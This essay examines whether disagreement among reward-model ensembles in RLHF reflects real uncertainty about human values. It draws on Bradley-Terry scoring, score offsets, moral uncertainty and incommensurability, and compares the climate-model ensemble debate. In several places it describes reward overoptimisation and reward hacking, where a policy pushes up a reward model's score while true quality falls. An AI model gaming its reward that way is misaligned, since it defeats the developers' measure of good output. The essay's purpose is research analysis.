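# Does disagreement among reward models reflect real uncertainty about values?

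## Reward models, ensembles and how their disagreement is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs by how much people would prefer them. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of outputs. They use its scores to train or steer another model, usually a language model, because people cannot judge every output themselves. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

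Reward models make mistakes, and a score alone doesn't reveal them. Many developers therefore train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. They tend to trust the result when the scores are similar, and discount it or ask a person when the scores differ widely. Climate scientists also run many models to get a range of projections, and for two decades they have argued over whether they can read that range as a probability.

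### From comparisons to scores

Much of the current method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

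With language models, people compare texts instead of clips. A person reads a prompt and two outputs and marks one as better. Sometimes a large language model does this instead, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a "head" that produces a single number $r(x,y)$, the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$.

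What connects scores to choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88 and four points 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins.

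Training adjusts the model's parameters to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the output the person chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which causes a problem discussed below.

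### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_0$ is the same model before training. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving it.

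Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ outputs for a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. This also shifts the distribution of outputs, by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The bound grows slowly, from about 1.8 for 16 outputs to about 8.4 for 12,500, the maximum number per prompt in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

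Best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning both search for outputs that the reward model scores highly. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a harder search turns up more overrated outputs. Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score until true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true ones. They then trained other reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. As the search moved further from the starting model, the gold score rose and then fell under both methods.

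Definitions vary a little. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for the stretch where more reward strictly lowers true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the same problem by a threshold past which true reward drops below its earlier level while the reward model's score keeps climbing. A plateau counts only under the looser definition. In practice the developer has no gold model and sees only the climbing score. Ensembles are attractive mainly because they might give early warning that the score has become unreliable.

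### Ways of building an ensemble

A single reward model gives the probability that people will prefer one output to another. A probability of 0.5 means that the two outputs have equal scores and that people's choices between them should split evenly. The model gives the same probability whether that prediction is well founded or a wild guess. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) concludes that such models provide no measure of uncertainty about the reward, and lists the variance of an ensemble as one way to supply it.

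Ensembles vary in how much of the network their members share. The designs that need the least compute share nearly all of it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained one reward model on Google's Gemma-2B, froze the body of the network, and trained ten heads on top of it. Each head has 2,048 weights, and the ten members share the rest of the roughly two-billion-parameter network. Training the original model took 51 hours, and training the heads took seven. Melikidze and colleagues also used a frozen body, but with small neural networks as heads. Other developers give each member an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the layers of the shared network, or run one model repeatedly while switching off random parts of it ("dropout").

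Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five complete reward models from the same pretrained network, with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the head's initial weights and the order of the training data. Christiano and colleagues had also varied the data, training each member on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so that some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. Coste and colleagues decided against giving any member less data because that makes the individual models worse.

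Ensemble members can also differ in their pretraining, though few developers can afford the repeated pretraining runs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes, with different seeds, and fine-tuned each version five times. This produced 25 reward models per task and size. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were more robust than ensembles whose members shared one.

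A cheaper way to get variety is to start from base models that other people have already trained. *BaseReward* (2025) combined reward models built on Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 3, which come from different developers. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) paired general-purpose language models from different vendors, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had each grade outputs against a written rubric. These judges are not strictly reward models, since nobody trained them on comparisons for the task, but developers use their scores and disagreements in the same way.

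### The mean and the spread

Suppose an ensemble has $K$ members with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The ensemble's score for an output is normally the mean, and the usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation around it:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad s(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

Either $s$ or its square, the variance, can serve as the spread. Suppose five members score one output 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.4, and another 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. Both outputs have a mean of 1.0, but $s$ is 0.38 for the first and 0.07 for the second. A developer who relies on the ensemble would treat the first output's mean score as much less reliable.

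Some authors compute the standard deviation by dividing by $K$ instead of $K-1$, which lowers it by about a tenth for a five-member ensemble. Liu and colleagues instead use the range (the highest rating minus the lowest) divided by the length of the rating scale. For two judges, this carries the same information as the standard deviation.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, groups them by how they use the spread. Developers lower the reward where the spread is large, drop those outputs from training, or use the spread to choose which comparisons to have labelled next. Several of these methods use the interval $\bar r \pm \beta s$ and call its ends confidence bounds. The name can mislead, because the developer picks $\beta$, whereas the multiplier in a textbook confidence interval follows from a sampling model and a chosen error rate.

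### Why the raw spread can be an artefact

Since the training loss depends only on score differences, it cannot fix the level of the scores. Add any constant $C(x)$ to every score for a prompt, and the difference between two outputs stays the same:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+C(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+C(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The constant can be different for every prompt, and more comparisons won't determine it. Each member of an ensemble ends up with its own constants, so measuring disagreement by the raw spread of scores also counts differences that have nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

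Here are two members, A and B, scoring two outputs for each of two prompts.

| | A | B | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, output 1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.83 |
| Prompt 1, output 2 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 2.83 |
| Prompt 1, difference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, output 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.57 |
| Prompt 2, output 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Prompt 2, difference | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.13 |

A and B both predict that 88% of choices on prompt 1 will go to output 1. The raw spread is five times as large there as on prompt 2, even though on prompt 2 they disagree about which output is better. A developer who sends every output with a spread above 1 for human review would therefore send the outputs for prompt 1 but not those for prompt 2.

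How much this matters depends on how the developer combines the scores. The mean is safe for choosing among outputs to one prompt, since the constants average to a single number that shifts all candidates equally. Such an offset cannot change which candidate wins best-of-$n$, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. The minimum and the median are less reliable. On prompt 1, B gives the lowest score to both outputs, so an ensemble that takes the minimum uses only B's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues call these statistics "meaningless" when members have different constants.

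Even within one prompt, the offsets can distort the spread. Suppose A scores two outputs 2.5 and 1.5, and B scores them −2.5 and −1.5. After subtracting the offsets of +2 and −2, the models disagree equally about both outputs, with scores half a point either side of zero. But the raw spreads are 3.54 and 2.12, so a rule that penalises spread would favour the second output only because of the offsets.

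A large raw spread in a real ensemble is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Banerjee and colleagues measured the variance of the raw scores that their ten heads gave to preferred outputs on four sets of benchmark prompts. The median variance was above 3.81 on every set, and some values reached 10. Constant offsets between the heads could have produced all of this variance, so the team also measured the variance of the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs. That variance would have been zero if the heads differed only by a constant. It was above zero, so at least part of their disagreement was about preferences.

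One remedy is to centre the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. On prompt 1 this would move both members' scores to 1.0 and −1.0, and the spread would vanish. Prompt 2 already satisfies the condition and keeps its spread, as it should. *RewardUQ* adds a similar term when training ensembles of heads and calls the step crucial and often overlooked. Without it, the standard deviations can be large by accident. The penalty acts on the training pairs, so offsets may still be large on unfamiliar prompts.

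Rescaling each member over the whole dataset is a weaker fix. Afrin and Shihab subtract each member's average score and divide by a scale factor, because judges from different sources may use quite different scales. But if a member scores responses two points too high on half the prompts and two points too low on the other half, its average offset is zero, so subtracting its average score doesn't remove these prompt-level offsets. In their analysis, the expected disagreement still contains a separate term for them.

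The other remedy is to take the spread of score differences, as in the third and sixth rows of the table. The constants then cancel exactly, on any prompt. But the spread now describes a pair of outputs, so a developer who wants a figure for a single output has to choose something to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem in a similar way. To choose which clips to show people, they used the variance of the members' predicted preferences, which also depend only on score differences. However, probabilities flatten out at the extremes. If one member puts the gap at four points and another at eight, they predict 0.98 and 0.9997, and their disagreement almost disappears.

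Once the offsets are removed, the spread at least measures how differently the members rank and separate outputs. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* treats the spread as useful only if the variance tracks the real uncertainty about the reward. The remaining questions are what an ensemble's spread measures, given how developers build the members, and what a large or small spread would justify a developer in doing.

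## What "uncertainty about values" can mean

Researchers often describe an ensemble's spread as uncertainty about what people want, or about human values, but those phrases can refer to at least five different conditions. More preference data would help with only some of them, and the spread doesn't reflect all of them.

| Condition | Definition | Would more comparisons of the same kind reduce it? |
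|---|---|---|
| Estimation uncertainty | The data are too few to fix how often people would choose one output over another | Yes |
| Underspecification | Models that fit the data equally well give different answers on new kinds of output | No, but comparisons of a different kind could |
| Rater disagreement | The people whose preferences the data record really do differ | No, they only measure the split more precisely |
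| Moral uncertainty | Someone does not know what is in fact good or right, as opposed to what people say they prefer | Only so far as people's preferences are evidence of what is right |
| Incomparability or vagueness | No fact settles which output is better | No |

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the process that generates the data, such as label noise, and more of the same data cannot reduce it. It describes epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about that process, which should shrink as data accumulate. Someone who knew the exact probability of every label would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if many of those probabilities were 0.5.

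Under this scheme, disagreement among raters is aleatoric uncertainty, and estimation uncertainty is epistemic. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to an ensemble of three models, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for every output. The paper treats the variance as the variability of human preferences, and the largest gap between the models' scores as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

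Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or as chance depends on what the model can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that somebody who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. The uncertainty would then count as epistemic, even though a coin toss is the standard example of chance. Preferences work the same way. Suppose that every tenant prefers one of two answers on rent control, every landlord prefers the other, and there are equal numbers of each. A model given only the answers can do no better than predict 0.5, while a model also given whether a tenant or a landlord is choosing can predict every choice.

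Researchers also disagree about when epistemic uncertainty is large. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a case where only two candidate models remain, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models could still explain the data. The same ambiguity arises when an ensemble splits into two confident groups that disagree. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, blame the division of uncertainty into just these two categories. Researchers want names for more than two quantities, so they give the same name to different ones.

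### Too little data and the wrong data

Suppose 70% of people would choose output 1 over output 2. A developer who asks $n$ people at random gets an estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$, which is 0.14 for ten people and 0.014 for a thousand. This is the simplest form of estimation uncertainty. An ensemble shows it only if the members' data differ. If seven of the ten people chose output 1 and each member trains on its own resample of the ten answers, as in Christiano and colleagues' design, the members' estimates scatter by about 0.14. If every member trains on the same ten answers and finds the best fit, they all predict 0.7.

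D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models can still behave very differently on other data. For example, if the longer answer in every training pair is also the more accurate one, a model that rewards length and a model that rewards accuracy will predict the comparisons equally well. They will disagree only when comparing a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one. Asking more people about the same training pairs would not reduce this underspecification.

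Reward models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about which response is best. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 three-billion-parameter reward models to score summaries. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate summaries, they gave their highest scores to different ones more than half the time.

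Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that in some cases no amount of the usual data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, a model might have to predict labels for two kinds of input after a hidden coin flip. Labels of the first kind are random and unrelated to the coin, while every label of the second kind matches it. If all the training labels are of the first kind, the best prediction for the second is still 0.5 after a million labels, but one label of the second kind would determine the rest. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce. A developer can't tell from a single number for epistemic uncertainty whether to collect more data or different data.

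A large dataset may contain a few informative examples by luck. In a noisy version of the hidden-coin case, Young finds that $n$ examples are almost useless unless at least about one in $n$ is of the informative kind. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need at least one, and preferably several, in which brevity and accuracy conflict.

The spread is an unreliable measure of underspecification. If some random seeds lead to the length rule and others to the accuracy rule, the members will disagree on exactly the pairs on which the two rules differ. But if length is easier to learn, every seed may lead to it, and the members will agree. Young trained eight-member ensembles on the noisy hidden-coin case, where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout (a fair coin toss has 0.693). The ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all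 the members converged on the same hedged prediction.

That experiment used networks that learn from many problems of the same type. Young derives a different result for a linear model with more parameters than data points, trained on one fixed dataset. The variance between ensemble members' predictions on a new input is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even when the data stay the same. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between these two settings, so their spread probably depends on training choices as well as on gaps in the data.

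### When people disagree

A developer could know everyone's preferences exactly and still find that people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes this disagreement by the fraction of annotators who prefer the first of two outputs for a given prompt. The table compares that fraction with the predictions of a two-member ensemble in three invented cases. The spread is the standard deviation of the members' predicted probabilities, so a constant offset between their scores doesn't affect it.

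| | Raters who choose output 1 | Members' predictions | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters split evenly | 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raters agree but members don't | 100% | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Raters share a prejudice | 100% | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

In the first case, both members have correctly learned that people are divided. In the second, people are unanimous and one member is badly wrong, an error that more data would probably correct. A developer who used the spread to find controversial outputs would miss the first case and wrongly flag the second.

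A popular formula is meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It takes the entropy of the mean prediction as the total uncertainty and the average entropy of the members' own predictions as the aleatoric part. The remainder is the epistemic part. The mean prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so the total is 0.69 nats in both. In the first case, the formula correctly classifies all of it as aleatoric. In the second, it classifies 0.33 nats as aleatoric, although the raters are unanimous. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that this happens because, with finite data, the terms only estimate how much uncertainty further data would leave or remove, and the estimates can be far off.

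A single reward model has no separate way to represent disagreement among people. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry formula can reflect a divided vote only through a smaller score difference. Two outputs get equal scores if nobody cares which one they receive, or if half the raters strongly prefer the first and the other half strongly prefer the second.

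Halpern and colleagues propose an ensemble whose members represent differences between people. For every pair of outputs, the share of members that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it, a property they call pairwise calibration. If 70% of annotators prefer output 1, members with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. They prove that a fairly small ensemble is enough, since the number of members needed to keep the average squared gap between the two shares below $\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Disagreement in such an ensemble reflects annotator disagreement by design and doesn't indicate that any member is mistaken. Ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds don't have this property.

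Even perfect pairwise calibration would not reveal who holds which views. Suppose raters split evenly on two questions, each with options A and B. Half of them might favour A on both questions and half B on both, or half might favour A on the first and B on the second, and the rest the reverse. Without the raters' identities, the data look the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues therefore accept any ensemble that matches the share of raters favouring each option, and do not try to reconstruct the actual groups.

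### Reward models that predict a variance

Another approach is to have one model predict a variance along with each score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced a method of this kind to deal with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. In one version, the value of each output $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(y)$. If a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

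$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Large values of $\sigma$ pull the predicted choice towards 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that $\sigma$ does not stand for uncertainty from limited data. It can stay large even with unlimited data.

They tested the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. They used the predicted means and variances to calculate how much of the variation in value the outputs explained. This was 89% for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 77% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 53% for one trained on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed, without an ensemble, that information was missing. The spread of an ensemble's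 predictions might not have shown this.

The model predicts a separate distribution for each output, so it can show that two outputs are controversial but not whether the same people object to both. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes this criticism, arguing that averaging over the hidden context ignores that a rater remains the same person from one comparison to the next.

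A more basic problem is that comparisons alone do not determine the variance. The loss depends on the difference in means relative to the standard deviations. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number does not change the predictions. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a 76% preference for the first output, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Because people compare only outputs for the same prompt, the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt. A developer who ranks prompts by predicted variance to find controversial ones may partly be ranking arbitrary multipliers.

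Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra yes-or-no labels, or "anchors", for individual outputs. One label records whether the output's value is above a low threshold $\tau_1$, and the other whether it is above a higher threshold $\tau_2$. If the probabilities of a yes are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

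With thresholds at −1 and 1, an output with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 give the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

The anchors improved accuracy much more on one benchmark than on another. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, a model that Fang and colleagues trained on the MultiPref dataset with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the same kind of model without anchors. On PPE-P, the model scored 58.2% with anchors and 57.7% without, and an ordinary reward model did slightly better than both, at 59.3%.

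It is less clear that the resulting variance measures disagreement among people. The anchor labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, and the thresholds were quantiles of the judges' scores. These labels can fix the scale, but they don't show how different people would have rated an output.

### Moral uncertainty

In the last row of the table above, every rater chooses output 1 because of a shared prejudice, such as one against answers written in a regional dialect. The ensemble members learn this prejudice and agree with each other, and a model that predicts variances also predicts no disagreement among the raters. More comparisons from the same people would only make the result look more certain.

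Some methods assume that this case doesn't occur. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers an agent's reward where an ensemble of value-estimating networks disagrees or where simulated annotators vary. Singha assumes that the reward can be far wrong only where at least one of these signals is high. But when a prejudice is shared, both signals are low no matter how wrong the reward is.

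To call the raters' choice wrong, though, one needs a standard other than the raters' choices. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses what to do when one is unsure of that standard. In one example, Alice could spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant empirical facts but still doesn't know whether she is obliged to donate the money, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

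Knowing other people's preferences would not settle what Alice ought to do. Suppose she learns that exactly 70% of people would choose the meal. Every model in an ideal ensemble would predict 0.7, so the models would not disagree, but she could still be uncertain. She might treat the 70% as evidence if she thinks that many people are unlikely to be wrong about such a thing, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

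MacAskill and colleagues represent this kind of uncertainty by credences, or degrees of belief, in different moral theories. Each theory assigns the options a "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing them. A reward model ensemble has a slightly similar structure, with models in place of theories and weights in place of credences, but its members all estimate how people choose, while moral theories are rival answers to the question of what one ought to do. The models usually have equal weight because the same procedure produced them. A person's credence in a moral theory should depend on the reasons for believing it, and training another model with a new random seed doesn't provide such a reason.

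The variance calculation doesn't carry over to moral theories either. On many theories, choiceworthiness has no natural zero or unit, so if a function $C$ represents the theory, $kC + c$ also represents it for any constant $c$ and any positive $k$. Subtracting each theory's average would remove $c$, much as centring does for reward models, but $k$ would remain. Without some way of comparing units between theories, the variance across them is arbitrary. Other theories only rank the options, or leave some of them unranked, so there are no distances from which to calculate a variance. MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness except where the expectation is not well defined.

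The strongest reply is that values are preferences of the right kind, so what is good for people is whatever they would want if they were well informed and thought clearly. On this view, moral uncertainty becomes largely uncertainty about preferences. Whether the raters' dislike of the dialect is a mistake depends on whether they would still mark those answers down if they knew more and had thought about it, which better data could in principle show. In Young's terms, the developer needs data from a different source, such as people who have had time and information, rather than more quick comparisons.

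This reply is convincing for matters like the tone of an email, where it is hard to see what could make one version better other than people liking it more on reflection. It is less convincing where people's interests conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit of value each and the other 20% better off by ten units each. Users gain 1.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons go against including it.

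Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary reward modelling ranks outputs by their average probability of winning a comparison, which voting theorists call the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer who knew the averages would still have to decide whether to maximise them or to give extra weight to poorer students. That is a moral question, and so is whether the informed-preference view is true.

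### When no fact settles which is better

So far we have assumed that for each pair of outputs, either one is better or they are equally good, even if nobody knows which. Many philosophers doubt that this is always so. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They argue that such cases don't seem to result from missing knowledge, since studying the options further or asking experts would not help.

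Philosophers disagree about why some comparisons are hard. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the example of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Some philosophers hold that there is an answer but we don't know it. Others hold that the two are incomparable, so even an omniscient judge could not rank them. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague and that hard cases are borderline ones, where it is neither true nor false that one is better. Chang defends the possibility that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. These disputes are still open. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, for instance, challenges Broome's claim that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. If hard cases have answers we don't know, they are just more uncertainty about what is good. On the other accounts, there may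 be no correct ranking to find.

Joseph Raz proposed a well-known test for such cases. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either.

Reward scores cannot reproduce this pattern. If neither career scores higher than the other, their scores are equal. The improved legal career scores higher than the original one, so it must also score higher than the musical one. More generally, Rabinowicz notes that no assignment of numbers can represent incommensurable items, even if the numbers serve only to rank them.

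Suppose a developer collects comparisons anyway. People split evenly between law and music, nearly all prefer the improved legal career to the original, and they still split evenly between the improved legal career and music. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit all three results at once. The members of an ensemble may all learn the same compromise and so show no disagreement.

More data would make the pattern clearer but wouldn't explain it, because disagreement among raters can produce the same figures. Half the raters might firmly prefer any legal career to any musical one, and the other half the reverse. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer would at least have to record each rater's choices and question the same raters again.

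### What a value estimate could be calibrated against

Calibration means that stated uncertainty matches how often the estimates turn out to be wrong. A projection of rainfall in 2040 can eventually be checked against the rainfall measured that year. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that evaluating any predictive model requires an outside reference, which can itself be imperfect. For reward models, the available reference depends on the kind of uncertainty.

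A good check for estimation uncertainty and rater disagreement is to ask more people and compare their choices with the predicted shares. Checking for underspecification requires people to judge outputs unlike the training data, such as those a language model produces after heavy optimisation, because calibration tests on familiar data can miss the problem. Calibration can mislead on the new inputs too. Young notes that in the hidden-coin case, a prediction of 0.5 passes every calibration check because it is right on average over many such coins, even though one label from the right place would have removed the uncertainty.

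Nobody can later observe whether an assistant should have urged Alice to donate her £20. Developers could instead use the verdicts of people who have deliberated at length, or check whether users later regret taking the advice. These methods test predictions about people, and they test claims about what is right only if we add a moral premise, for example that deliberation improves moral judgement. Someone who holds the informed-preference view already accepts such a premise, and can reasonably calibrate against deliberated preferences. Without that premise, developers could confirm that careful judges approve of outputs with a stated confidence of 90% in 90% of cases, and still not know how often the judges are right. If two options are incommensurable, there is no correct ranking for the stated confidence to match.

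## The climate debate: when a spread of models can be read as a probability

A projection of the temperature in 2090 at least concerns something that people will be able to measure. But climate scientists can't wait until then to find out how reliable the projection is, so they need another basis for giving it a probability. Many have looked for one in the spread of their models. Others deny that a result is about one-third likely just because a third of the models project it.

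### How the range of models became a measure of uncertainty

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Clouds and many other processes are smaller than a box, so modellers represent their overall effect with simplified formulas. Research centres choose different formulas, and adjusting the numbers in one model's formulas does not turn it into another model. Scientists call uncertainty about these choices "structural uncertainty", and they explore it by running many models.

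The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) began in 1995 to run models from different centres through the same experiments. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) explain in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* that scientists originally compared the models to learn which results and errors they had in common and why they differed elsewhere. Scientists started using the collection to quantify uncertainty only later. By its third phase, CMIP3, the project had 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries.

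Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, trace the first probabilities of this kind to a 2001 paper by Räisänen and Palmer, who weighted 17 models equally. If 12 of them projected that a place would warm by more than 1°C by the time carbon dioxide doubled, the probability was 12/17, or 0.71. Räisänen and Palmer also showed how to use such probabilities to decide whether protection against an event was worth its cost.

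Giorgi and Mearns soon proposed unequal votes. They gave model $i$ the weight

$$R_i = \frac{\epsilon}{|B_i|}\times\frac{\epsilon}{|D_i|},$$

where $B_i$ is the model's error in simulating the region's present climate, $D_i$ is the distance of its projection from the weighted average of all the models, and $\epsilon$ is a measure of natural variability. The method does not penalise errors or distances smaller than $\epsilon$. A model therefore gains influence by matching observations and also by agreeing with the other models.

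Tebaldi and Knutti applied both methods to the same twenty or so models. The table gives some of the resulting probabilities for winter warming between 1980–1999 and 2080–2099 under a mid-range emissions scenario.

| Event | One vote each | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Western North America warms by more than 4°C | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Mediterranean warms by more than 3°C | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Northern Asia warms by more than 5°C | 0.67 | 1.00 |

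A planner in Spain would get either a one-in-three or a one-in-a-hundred chance from the same model runs, depending on the method. More computing would not settle which is right, because the methods rest on different assumptions about what a set of models is evidence for.

### The sampling objection

If 380 of 1,000 randomly chosen voters support a party, its support among all voters is probably close to 38%, because the pollster drew the sample from the population in question. The critics' first premise is that a count of climate models can be read as a probability only under similar conditions. The models must resemble draws from some population, and that population must be suitably related to the real climate. For example, its members might scatter around the true value. The second condition is needed because a random sample of models that all leave out the same process would accurately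 represent such models and could still be badly wrong about the climate.

The second premise is that CMIP ensembles don't meet this condition. They contain models from whichever centres had the interest, money and computing time to take part, so scientists call them ensembles of opportunity. Tebaldi and Knutti describe the sampling as "neither systematic nor random", and point out that the next collection could give a different distribution even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

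Published ranges have depended on which models ran each scenario. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, compared the CMIP3 projections for three emissions scenarios. Uncertainty should grow roughly in proportion to warming, yet the scenario with the highest emissions, which fewer models had run, had the narrowest range in 2100. When they kept only the models that had run all three scenarios, the ranges for the two lower ones became much narrower.

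Modellers also don't try to cover the range of what could happen. Each centre usually submits the version it considers best, so the philosopher Wendy Parker, quoted by Jebeile and Crucifix, calls the result "a collection of best guesses". Suppose twenty people guess the number of beans in a jar, and all say between 500 and 550. Each might admit that the number could be 300 or 900, but the spread of their guesses wouldn't show it. Similarly, once modellers have matched their model to observations, they seldom look for other settings that fit equally well but project a different future.

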